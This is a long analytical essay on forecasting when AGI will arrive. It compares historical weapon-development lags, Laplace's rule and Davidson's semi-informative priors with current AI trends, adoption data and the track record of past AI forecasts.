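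The sample is also small. Of the fifteen weapons, 47 percent arrived within ten years of funding, and the usual 95 percent interval around that figure would run from 21 to 73 percent if the weapons were independent cases drawn at random. They were not drawn at random, and they are not independent, since the missile and the satellite depended on the same engine.

The yearly probability of arrival also fell over time, from about 6 percent in the first 13 years after funding to about 1 percent afterward. In that later period, three weapons arrived in 243 combined years of waiting. The probability can fall even if no weapon becomes harder to build, because the easy ones arrive and leave the sample, and those still waiting are mostly the hard ones. A forecaster who gives a forty-year-old project the average yearly probability of all projects will therefore expect it too soon.

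### Wartime and peacetime

Four of the weapons received their full commitment during the Second World War: the homing torpedo, the guided bombs, the V-1 and the atomic bomb. Their median lag from first funding was five years, while the Kaplan–Meier median for the other eleven was 42 years.

That comparison makes war look far more effective than it was. The wartime group includes only weapons that reached service before the war ended, which leaves out the Kettering Bug of 1918 and the German atomic bomb. Armed forces at war also pick projects that look nearly ready, whereas the peacetime group includes nuclear-powered bombers and space lasers that were far from ready when funding began.

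Counting from full commitment makes a fairer test, although only seven of the weapons have a clear date for it.

| Committed in wartime | Years to fielding | Committed in peacetime | Years to fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo, 1941 | 1½ | Reconnaissance satellite, 1958 | 2½ |
| V-1, 1941 | 3 | Intercontinental missile, 1954 | 5 |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | 3 | V-2, 1936 | 8 |
| Guided bombs, 1939 | 4 | | |

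After full commitment, the median time was three years in war and five in peace. The satellite and the missile had a Soviet rival, which seems to have sped them up nearly as much as a war would have. The V-2, which took longest, had no foreign competitor, and its development ran into the war. Most of the difference between war and peace therefore arose before full commitment, while governments were deciding whether to spend the money. Once a forecaster knows that a government and a rival have both committed, knowing whether there is a war adds only a little.

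### Laplace's rule

The Kaplan–Meier estimate needs many similar cases. A forecaster of AGI has one project, which has failed every year since researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College meeting in 1956. Forecasters often handle a single unbroken run of failures with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on every day so far, and asked how sure that person should be of tomorrow's sunrise. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After *S* successes in *T* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is then

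(*S* + 1) ÷ (*T* + 2)

The rule has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. Zabell (1989) reviews the long debate over the rule.

One problem with Laplace's rule is that the answer depends on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without one is about 67 percent. If each year is a trial, it is about 52 percent. The paper proposes a replacement that does not depend on trial length. After *T* years without an event, the chance that it still does not happen in the next *t* years is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*). After 70 years without AGI, this gives a 12.5 percent chance of it in the next ten.

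Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait. By Laplace's rule, with a year as a trial, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Similarly, the rule suggests that a month-old building will stand for about one more month, although buildings usually last longer than that.

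### Davidson's formula

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster replace the 50 percent with a first-trial probability *f*, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. The forecaster also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Davidson prefers one, so the forecaster reasons as if there had been one success in 1/*f* trials before the work began. If *f* is 1/300, for example, the imagined record is one success and 299 failures.

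After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

The chance that the next year fails is one minus this. Multiplying the chances of failure for *m* years in a row makes almost everything cancel, since each year's top number is the same as the previous year's bottom number. What remains is the chance of arrival within *m* years:

*m* ÷ (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Davidson's report counts 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, and estimates the chance of AGI by 2036, 16 years later. With *f* = 1/300 the formula gives 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent, which matches the report. With Laplace's *f* = 1/2 it gives 16 ÷ 81, or 20 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) is a helpful guide to the method, but it gives the first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is the result for 2036, instead of a third of one percent.

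Under the formula, if *f* is 1/*N*, half the probability falls in the first *N* − 1 years, so choosing 1/300 gives a median wait of 299 years from when the work begins.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too much, because 50 failures are not surprising to someone who expected one success in a hundred tries. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which makes sense only for someone who already knew how hard the task was.

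The formula can be roughly tested against the weapons. Their median lag from first funding, including the failures, was 13 years, so *f* would be 1/14. The formula then predicts that 43 percent arrive within 10 years, 66 percent within 25 and 79 percent within 50, compared with Kaplan–Meier figures of 47, 60 and 78 percent. The agreement is good, but the test is weak because the median came from the same fifteen weapons. From first serious proposal, with *f* = 1/27, the formula predicts 28, 49 and 66 percent, compared with 20, 47 and 75 percent in the record. Davidson suggested a better test, which is to see how the method would have done on a list of what people in 1920 thought would matter in the twentieth century.

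### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes and described all the resulting arguments as fairly weak. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the blog post that accompanied the full report, explains that Davidson deliberately mixed classes that suggest high probabilities with classes that suggest low ones.

| Reference class | What it implies for *f* | Davidson's view of its value |
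|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
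| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class contains eleven technologies that scientists set out to build and did, taking a median of 75 years. A supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, defines a technology as feasible if many experts say it will be possible eventually and a reasonable share say it may be possible within decades.

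The second row is an estimate of how often a development changes work and society as much as AGI would, assuming this has happened twice in history. AGI in particular must be less likely in any year than some development of that kind. The third row is a check on the method. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and nobody expects even one within ten years, then *f* cannot be very high for all ten. The conjectures have the best data, with about one in 170 unsolved conjectures solved in a given year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

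Because every technology in the first class succeeded, Davidson admits a selection bias and says that the conservative estimate tries to adjust for it. A median of 75 years, taken at face value, implies *f* = 1/76, and the conservative estimate of 1/300 is about a quarter of that. The size of this adjustment is a judgement about how many failures are missing, not the result of counting failed projects. For the weapons, adding three known failures to the twelve successes raised the median from 9½ years to 13, a much smaller correction, but RAND's 1964 list suggests that a proper count of failures would raise it much further.

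One reader raised a different worry in the forum discussion *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. Lowering *f* because AGI is highly ambitious, and then counting the 65 years of failure, may use the same evidence twice, since people know AGI is that ambitious partly because of those failures. The worry is reasonable, and we can't settle it by asking what a careful person would have believed in 1956, because nobody can forget what happened afterwards. The worry has less force for the reference classes based on how often other technologies succeeded, because those figures do not use AI's own failures.

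Davidson ends up with a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of about 1/300.

### AGI at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026 the field will have had 70 failed years. With *f* = 1/300, the formula gives a probability of 10 ÷ (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent, for the ten years to the end of 2036. With *f* = 1/20, it gives 10 percent.

The value 1/20 implies a median of 19 years, which falls between the weapons' 13 years from funding and 26 years from proposal. A forecaster who thought AGI was about as hard to build as a typical weapon on the cards would therefore choose roughly this value.

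The other choice is when to start counting. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also considers 2000, about when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. A forecaster who thinks only today's methods matter might start in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That leaves only 14 failed years.

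| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 1/20 | 10% | 18% | 23% |

The first-trial probability affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 11 when counting starts in 1956 and by a factor of 24 when it starts in 2012. The start date changes it by a factor of 2.3 at most, and hardly at all for someone who starts out sceptical. For a forecaster who expected AGI to take 300 years, 70 years without it is no surprise and lowers the yearly chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent. For a forecaster who began at 5 percent, the chance drops to 1.1 percent. Low forecasts from this method therefore come almost entirely from initial scepticism rather than from the long run of failures.

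Davidson argues against values of *f* as high as 1/20 by allowing for a chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster put that chance at 20 percent. With *f* = 1/20, the chance of reaching 2020 without success was only 23 percent if AGI was possible. By 2020 the forecaster would therefore have to raise the chance that AGI is impossible to 52 percent, which Davidson finds implausible. With *f* = 1/300, that chance would rise only to 23 percent.

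Counting from 2012 avoids most of this problem, because 14 years of failure are not very surprising even at 1/20. The share for "impossible" would rise from 20 percent to about 30 by the end of 2026. But the forecaster then has to justify the start date without hindsight. In 1983, when DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a forecaster could have made the same case for starting again from zero. The year 2012 may be a better choice because AI has done so much since, but that argument uses evidence about AI itself, which the method is supposed to leave out.

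Very early start dates make less difference than one might expect. Davidson weights each ancient year by population, economic growth or technical progress, because technology advanced much more slowly then. If people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, the period before 1956 counts for between 139 and 220 modern years. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, then falls from 4.2 to about 3 percent.

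Two other versions define a trial by growth in AI research instead of by the year. In one, a trial is a one percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. In the other, it is a one percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities have grown quickly, so each recent year contains many trials. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 percent to 8 percent with the researcher-based trials and to 15 percent with the computing-based ones. Davidson's combined estimate was 8 percent, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, and he considered anything from 1 to 18 percent reasonable. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the combined estimate falls to 4.6 percent.

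### Is a year of research like a lottery ticket?

Davidson's method treats each year as a draw with the same unknown chance of success. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader said this was nothing like "a remotely sane model". The reader argued that the chance of achieving any invention stays near zero until the prerequisites are in place, and then success becomes almost inevitable.

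Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison's light bulb. Edison's team tried thousands of plant materials as filaments before finding one that worked, and they would have finished much sooner had they tried carbonised cotton first. Each material was something like a lottery ticket. The critic accepted this for Edison's search but pointed out that the search was a short stage at the end of a long history. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric bulb however many materials they tried. Humphry Davy made a short-lived bulb in the early nineteenth century, and the first patent came about 40 years before Edison's.

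The weapons record supports the critic on this point. Even with luck, the Air Force could not have built an intercontinental missile in 1947, because the light hydrogen bomb and the blunt nose cone did not yet exist. In February 1954 the Teapot committee forecast that the missile would take six years, which was nearly exact. The chance of success was close to zero for most of the lag and close to one at the end.

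One of Davidson's three replies is that a forecaster can start counting later, once success has become possible. This fits the rule in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that an invention is late only if it took abnormally long. But the chance of success rises gradually, and no single year marks when it became possible.

A better reply is to build the prerequisites into the model. Davidson supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of work at the same 25 percent. The chance in the early years then falls to almost nothing, as the critic says it should, and the chance in later years rises to compensate. Seen from 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent in the simple model to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a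 hundred. When the achievements must come one after another, the effect is similar but larger. After a few decades, the simple model and the more realistic ones give probabilities that differ by less than a factor of two.

The last reply is that the formula can be read without any lottery tickets, as a broad spread of belief about how long AGI will take. On that reading, the answer depends mostly on the inputs, and another curve with the same inputs would give much the same result. Davidson argues for this in an appendix but says the argument is not conclusive.

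These replies work because the model includes no information about how many prerequisites remain. A forecaster who has that information can get a very different result. Starting from Laplace's generous 50 percent for each achievement, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent if one achievement is still missing after 64 years of trying, and 0.8 percent if three independent ones are. Such information can also raise the estimate. A forecaster in early 1954 who knew that the nose cone was solved and that a light bomb was on the way would have been foolish to use the average yearly probability of past weapons.

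The objection therefore does little to weaken the formula as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the state of the field. But it does show that the formula quickly becomes less useful once someone can say which obstacles remain. Davidson describes the result as a prior, to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself, and did adjust it. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson said that AI capable of taking over from humanity was "pretty likely" within 20 years.

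## How far the weapons resemble advanced AI

A forecaster who gives AGI a first-trial probability of 1/20 in Davidson's formula is treating it as about as hard to build as a typical weapon on the record cards. That is reasonable only if the things that delayed the weapons also delay AI. Six questions help check this, and a forecaster should answer them for one AI capability at a time, because "AI" covers targets as different as a torpedo and a space laser.

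| Question | Weapon rates carry over best if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which lag matters? | The forecast is about first use by an organisation | Estimate the wait until it works and the wait until it spreads separately |
| Is the goal one device with a clear test? | Yes | Expect a disputed date, and a later one if many abilities must all be present |
| What is the obstacle? | A known component, or money | Use the rate of scientific discoveries, which is even less certain |
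| Who pays? | A government, for its own forces | Give less weight to delays caused by changes of policy |
| How do the inputs grow? | In jumps, by decree | Follow the inputs instead of the calendar |
| Does the technology speed up its own development? | No | Treat the weapon rate as too low, by an unknown amount |

### One device or a range of abilities

Observers could agree on whether an Atlas missile had flown its full range, but there is no comparable test for AGI because it covers virtually every cognitive task.

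The best-known measure of progress comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

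METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each one. METR warns that a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could automate every job. Agents do worse on messier work, and the people METR times are new to the project, so they are slower than someone who knows it. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An AI could therefore match experts in programming long before it matched them in all the other abilities that AGI requires.

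A goal that needs several technologies is less likely to be reached on time, and the weapons give a rough idea of how much less. Of the fifteen on the cards, 47 percent arrived within ten years of first funding. If a goal required two such weapons and their arrivals were independent, the chance of having both in ten years would be 22 percent, and the chance of having three would be 10 percent. AI abilities are far from independent, because a new model usually improves at many tasks at once, so needing several of them lowers the odds less.

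### What is missing

Engineers who wanted a long-range missile knew which components they lacked. By 1954 the Teapot committee knew what work remained, which is why its six-year forecast was so accurate. Drone builders mostly lacked money and customers, and the atomic bomb depended on nuclear fission, which was not discovered until December 1938.

There is no agreed list of the obstacles that remain before AGI. In October 2024, Roots of Progress (2024) named little memory, weak planning and poor fact-checking among AI's shortcomings, and expected all of them to be fixed in time. Less than two years later, agents could by themselves perform tasks, evaluate the results and make improvements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). That list got shorter quickly, but there may be other obstacles that nobody has listed.

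The history of neural networks is a warning about this, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have named what they still lacked. By Brooks's account, it took nearly seventy years of research to get from the first computational models of neurons, published in 1943, to the deep networks that took over image labelling in 2012, and people declared the approach dead many times in between.

Korzekwa distinguishes uncertainty from poor understanding. The chemists who worked on penicillin disagreed about its solubility and stability, but they agreed that the mould was producing something that stopped bacteria, and they mostly knew which questions were still open. AI researchers disagree about the more basic question of whether present methods can produce AGI at all. Korzekwa expects such disputes to last until someone demonstrates the capability, so expert consensus probably won't come in time to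 help forecasters.

### Who pays, and how steadily

Governments paid for nearly all the weapons in the record. When a weapon has only one customer, its development stops if that customer loses interest, as happened with the MX-774 missile and the nuclear-powered bomber. Much of the lag is time that governments spent undecided.

AI companies can sell unfinished versions of what they are trying to build. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users and two million business customers, so it earns money from models that fall well short of AGI. A government that lost interest would not end the work, but investors could, as they did with the Hyperloop transport companies. Brooks notes that all of those companies have now closed.

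The money and computing power behind AI have also grown fairly steadily, whereas missile budgets rose and fell by decree. For the weapons, the yearly probability of arrival fell as the years passed. If the main obstacle to AI is a quantity of computing power, the probability should rise as the inputs approach the required amount. This is why Davidson's version that counts growth in computing power instead of years gives a much higher chance of AGI by 2036. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow.

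### A technology that helps to build itself

AI now does much of the work of designing its successor, which none of the weapons studied here did. How much of that work it does is the most important difference between AI and these weapons.

METR had privileged access to Anthropic, a leading AI company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold (2 raised to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also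 needs computing power for experiments, so doubling the staff's output would not double the pace.

If the remaining work on some capability would take ten years at the old pace, it would take just under six years at a constant 1.7 times that pace. If the speed-up started at 1.7 times and doubled every year, the work would take about two years and four months. The history of the weapons provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

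Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence for the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the material could help competitors, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. METR also says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a summary by a writer who expects rapid progress, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Seeing no bottleneck at twice the old pace is only moderate evidence that there is none at ten times the old pace.

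### From working to widely used

The weapon lags combine a capability lag, which runs from the start of work until something works, with an adoption lag, which runs from then until wide use. First fielding, the usual end date on the weapons' cards, falls partway through the adoption lag. The German missiles were fielded less than two years after their first successful test. For the drone, even the Queen Bee came 16 years after the first successful test, and wide use took until this century.

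The best source on current American weapons is the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO measures the time from programme start to initial operational capability, when some units have received a system and can operate and maintain it. That point is close to first fielding.

| US major defence programmes, 2026 | Number | Average time from programme start |
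|---|---|---|
| Already at initial operational capability | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Not yet there, by their current plans | 17 | 149 months (over 12 years) |
| No date reported, or date classified | 15 | Unknown |

GAO puts the average programme length across the whole portfolio at just over 12 years, up from almost 12 a year earlier, when the average had risen by 18 months. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, GAO calls 12 years too slow to keep pace with rapidly advancing technology. An Army Times (2026) headline wrongly described the programmes as 12 years behind schedule; 12 years is their average total length.

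Even so, 12 years is probably too low, for the same reason that a list of successful weapons makes lags look short. The average leaves out six programmes so late that they have no new date, and programmes drop out of it when the Pentagon cancels them. The Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the Navy's Constellation frigate and the ground control system for GPS satellites had been in development for over seven, five and 13 years respectively when officials ended them or moved to end them.

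The seven weapons from 1939 to 1960 with a clear date of full commitment took one and a half to eight years to reach service. A present-day American programme takes longer than the slowest of them. The groups are not strictly comparable, because GAO's programmes include aircraft carriers and submarines, and the older weapons were chosen because they were famous.

GAO blames immature technology for much of the delay. The Pentagon has a faster route that is meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had technologies at readiness level 6 or lower when they started, and some were at 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were already at level 7 or higher, reached full-rate production within five years. The Queen Bee and the Lightning Bug were also quick because they were converted from existing aircraft and used mature technology.

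Commercial AI spreads much faster. OpenAI reached its billion users less than four years after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that Americans took up generative AI at work faster than they took up the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. By May 2026, 62 percent of Americans surveyed used it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

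The four-year and 12-year figures are not quite comparable, because GAO starts counting before the weapon exists and the ChatGPT figure starts from a finished product. The intercontinental missile is a fairer comparison, having taken about ten years from its first full-range flight to wide use. Unlike ChatGPT, which a new user can reach with only a phone, a missile needs silos, crews and spare parts.

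Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals, and its effects on their work have been slower still. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the share was about 10 percent. The bureau then widened its question from producing goods and services to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which relays the Census data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. Part of the rise between the old series and the new one comes from the change in wording.

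In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms told the bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

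Brooks expects software to take 20 years or more to spread and far longer to reshape an economy. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". Figures for individual use support the reader's view, but those for employment and productivity so far support Brooks.

### Weapons, engines or trend lines

The main argument for using the weapon record is that it corrects two opposite mistakes. People who have just seen an impressive demonstration tend to forget cases like the drone, which flew in 1918 and changed warfare a century later. People used to gradual improvement tend to forget how abruptly a new principle can raise performance. By Korzekwa's figures, the energy in a given weight of conventional explosive rose 20 percent in the century before 1945. By 1960 some nuclear weapons released a thousand times as much energy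 for their weight as the first one had. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser.

The weapon dates also come from outside the AI debate. The first Atlas, for example, went on alert in 1959 for reasons unrelated to AGI. But an analyst still chooses which weapons to list. Korzekwa's examples began as candidates for sudden change, and he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong.

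Others prefer to compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity. Like AI, these had many uses and private buyers paid for them, while the weapons are a poor match in both respects. Roots of Progress says that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping out mines in 1712, but took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a century to drive ships and locomotives. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after the engine's introduction. Railways at first increased the number of draft horses, because goods still had to get from the station to the farm. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, since owners had to replace one central power source with a motor on each machine and then rearrange the building. The essay's guess is that the transition to AI will take decades.

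Someone who prefers the weapons as a comparison can reply that the famous engines all succeeded, so their class includes no failures like the railgun or the nuclear-powered bomber. Their histories also start from the first practical engine, so they measure adoption. They can help estimate how long firms will take to reorganise around AGI, but not how long researchers will take to build it, which Davidson tried to estimate with his reference classes.

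Forecasters who extrapolate trends in computing power and task length reply to both groups that they measure AI itself. The weapon record gives them some support, since the computing figures in DARPA's 1983 Strategic Computing plan pointed to roughly the right date for a self-driving vehicle. "AI 2027", a detailed scenario published in 2025, also did fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent. At either rate, something forecast to take two years would take about three.

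The weakness of the task-length trend is that it is unclear what length corresponds to full automation of coding, or even whether any finite length does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The update added other measures for that reason, including how much AI speeds up programmers.

Measuring the trend is getting harder too. METR (2026) found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending that line from GPT-5 puts a 16-hour horizon in the spring of 2027. But in May 2026, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That suggests progress was already ahead of the old line. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated how long the others would take. In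 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Trend forecasters can also be badly surprised. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version of Lifland's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied in November. It is fair to call the model overconfident, but progress was faster than expected, so the error is no reason to move towards the much lower weapon rates.

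Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But for the year 2027, Davidson's formula with a start in 1956 gives 1 in 90 if the first-trial probability is 1/20, and 1 in 370 if it is 1/300. Raising 1 in 90 to an even chance takes evidence that is about 90 times as likely if AGI is about to arrive as if it is not, and raising 1 in 370 takes evidence that is about 370 times as likely. All the progress in AI since 2012 could be evidence that strong, though METR's report alone could not. If it is, the forecast depends almost entirely on the evidence about AI, and the choice of weapon rate makes little difference.

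### Three targets

The first target is an AI that replaces the best human AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues consider this target met when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a fully autonomous military unit, whose machines move, find targets, decide and fire without a person directing them. The third is AGI.

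| Question | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Fully autonomous military units | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lag matters? | Capability, since its maker would use it at once | Mostly adoption | Capability for its arrival, adoption for its effects |
| One device, clear test? | Partly: one job, but outsiders can't easily check | Partly: each machine has a test, but its autonomy is invisible | No |
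| Known component or money missing? | Disputed | Mostly: reliable recognition of people | Disputed |
| Government pays? | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Inputs change by decree? | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Develops without its own help? | No | Mostly | No |
| Resemblance to the weapons | Weak | Strong | Weak |

Trends are a better guide than the weapon record to when an automated AI researcher will arrive. Lifland and colleagues all expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. The weapon record is still useful for judging the chance of a deliberate slowdown, because governments stopped several feasible weapons.

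Forecasters can apply the weapon rates with some confidence only to autonomous units. An American programme that started now and took the average 12 years would equip its first units around the end of 2038. Programmes can go much worse than that. GAO found that after three efforts in eight years to develop headgear that lays digital information over a soldier's view, the Army had nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and were going into storage. War shortens the time to fielding, as it did for the V-1. In Ukraine, lock-on guidance for attack drones went from rare to common in about a year. The software in autonomous units improves at the pace of commercial AI, so an army that already has the vehicles could make them autonomous with an update, and the 12-year average would not apply.

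AGI resembles the weapons least, because it meets almost none of the criteria on the list. A rate drawn from the weapons is a defensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but hardly anyone is in that position now. The slow spread of past technologies is a better guide to what firms would do with AGI once it existed. That comparison may also fail, because factory owners had to work out for themselves how to rearrange their buildings around the electric motor, whereas AGI could do much of the planning for firms.

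## How forecasts and dismissals of AI have fared

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and critics have been rejecting their predictions for almost as long. The procedure for scoring dismissals of weapons also works for both kinds of statement.

### Simon, Dreyfus and Lighthill

Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, made the best-known early forecast. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. Most quotations leave out his explanation that he meant what would be technically possible, and that he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. Even in that narrower sense, the forecast had not come true by 1985 or by December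 2026.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Both achievements took almost four times as long as forecast.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote for RAND in 1965. He argued that early successes on simple, rule-bound tasks would not extend to tasks such as understanding language, because people rely on context and a vague sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as rules. He concluded that further progress needed a different kind of computer, for which the human brain was the only model. The methods of the day did stall, as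 he predicted, but he was wrong about needing a different kind of computer, since today's language models run on digital chips. His criticism of the methods has held up better, because these models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

In 1973 James Lighthill, a British specialist in fluid dynamics, surveyed AI research for the Science Research Council, which funded work in the field. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply with every step a program looks ahead. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess program that looks six turns ahead faces 729 million sequences. In a televised debate that year, Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Britain then limited its support for AI research to a few universities.

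| Date | Who | Claim | Type or deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be chess champion | 1968 | Failed; happened in 1997 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Failed; not yet true |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Existing methods will stall on harder tasks | Not soon (10 years) | Held |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Digital computers cannot master language | Impossible | Failed by the 2020s |
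| 1973 | Lighthill | General AI research will go on disappointing | Not soon (10 years) | Held |
| 1973 | Lighthill | The general-purpose robot is a mirage | Impossible | Held so far |

Lighthill was an outsider to AI, so his remarks only loosely fit the definition of an expert dismissal.

### A tournament with outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 169 people to predict developments related to threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The four below concerned AI, and the percentages show the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

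| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022 the experts had expected the gold medal in 2030, as Gizmodo reports.

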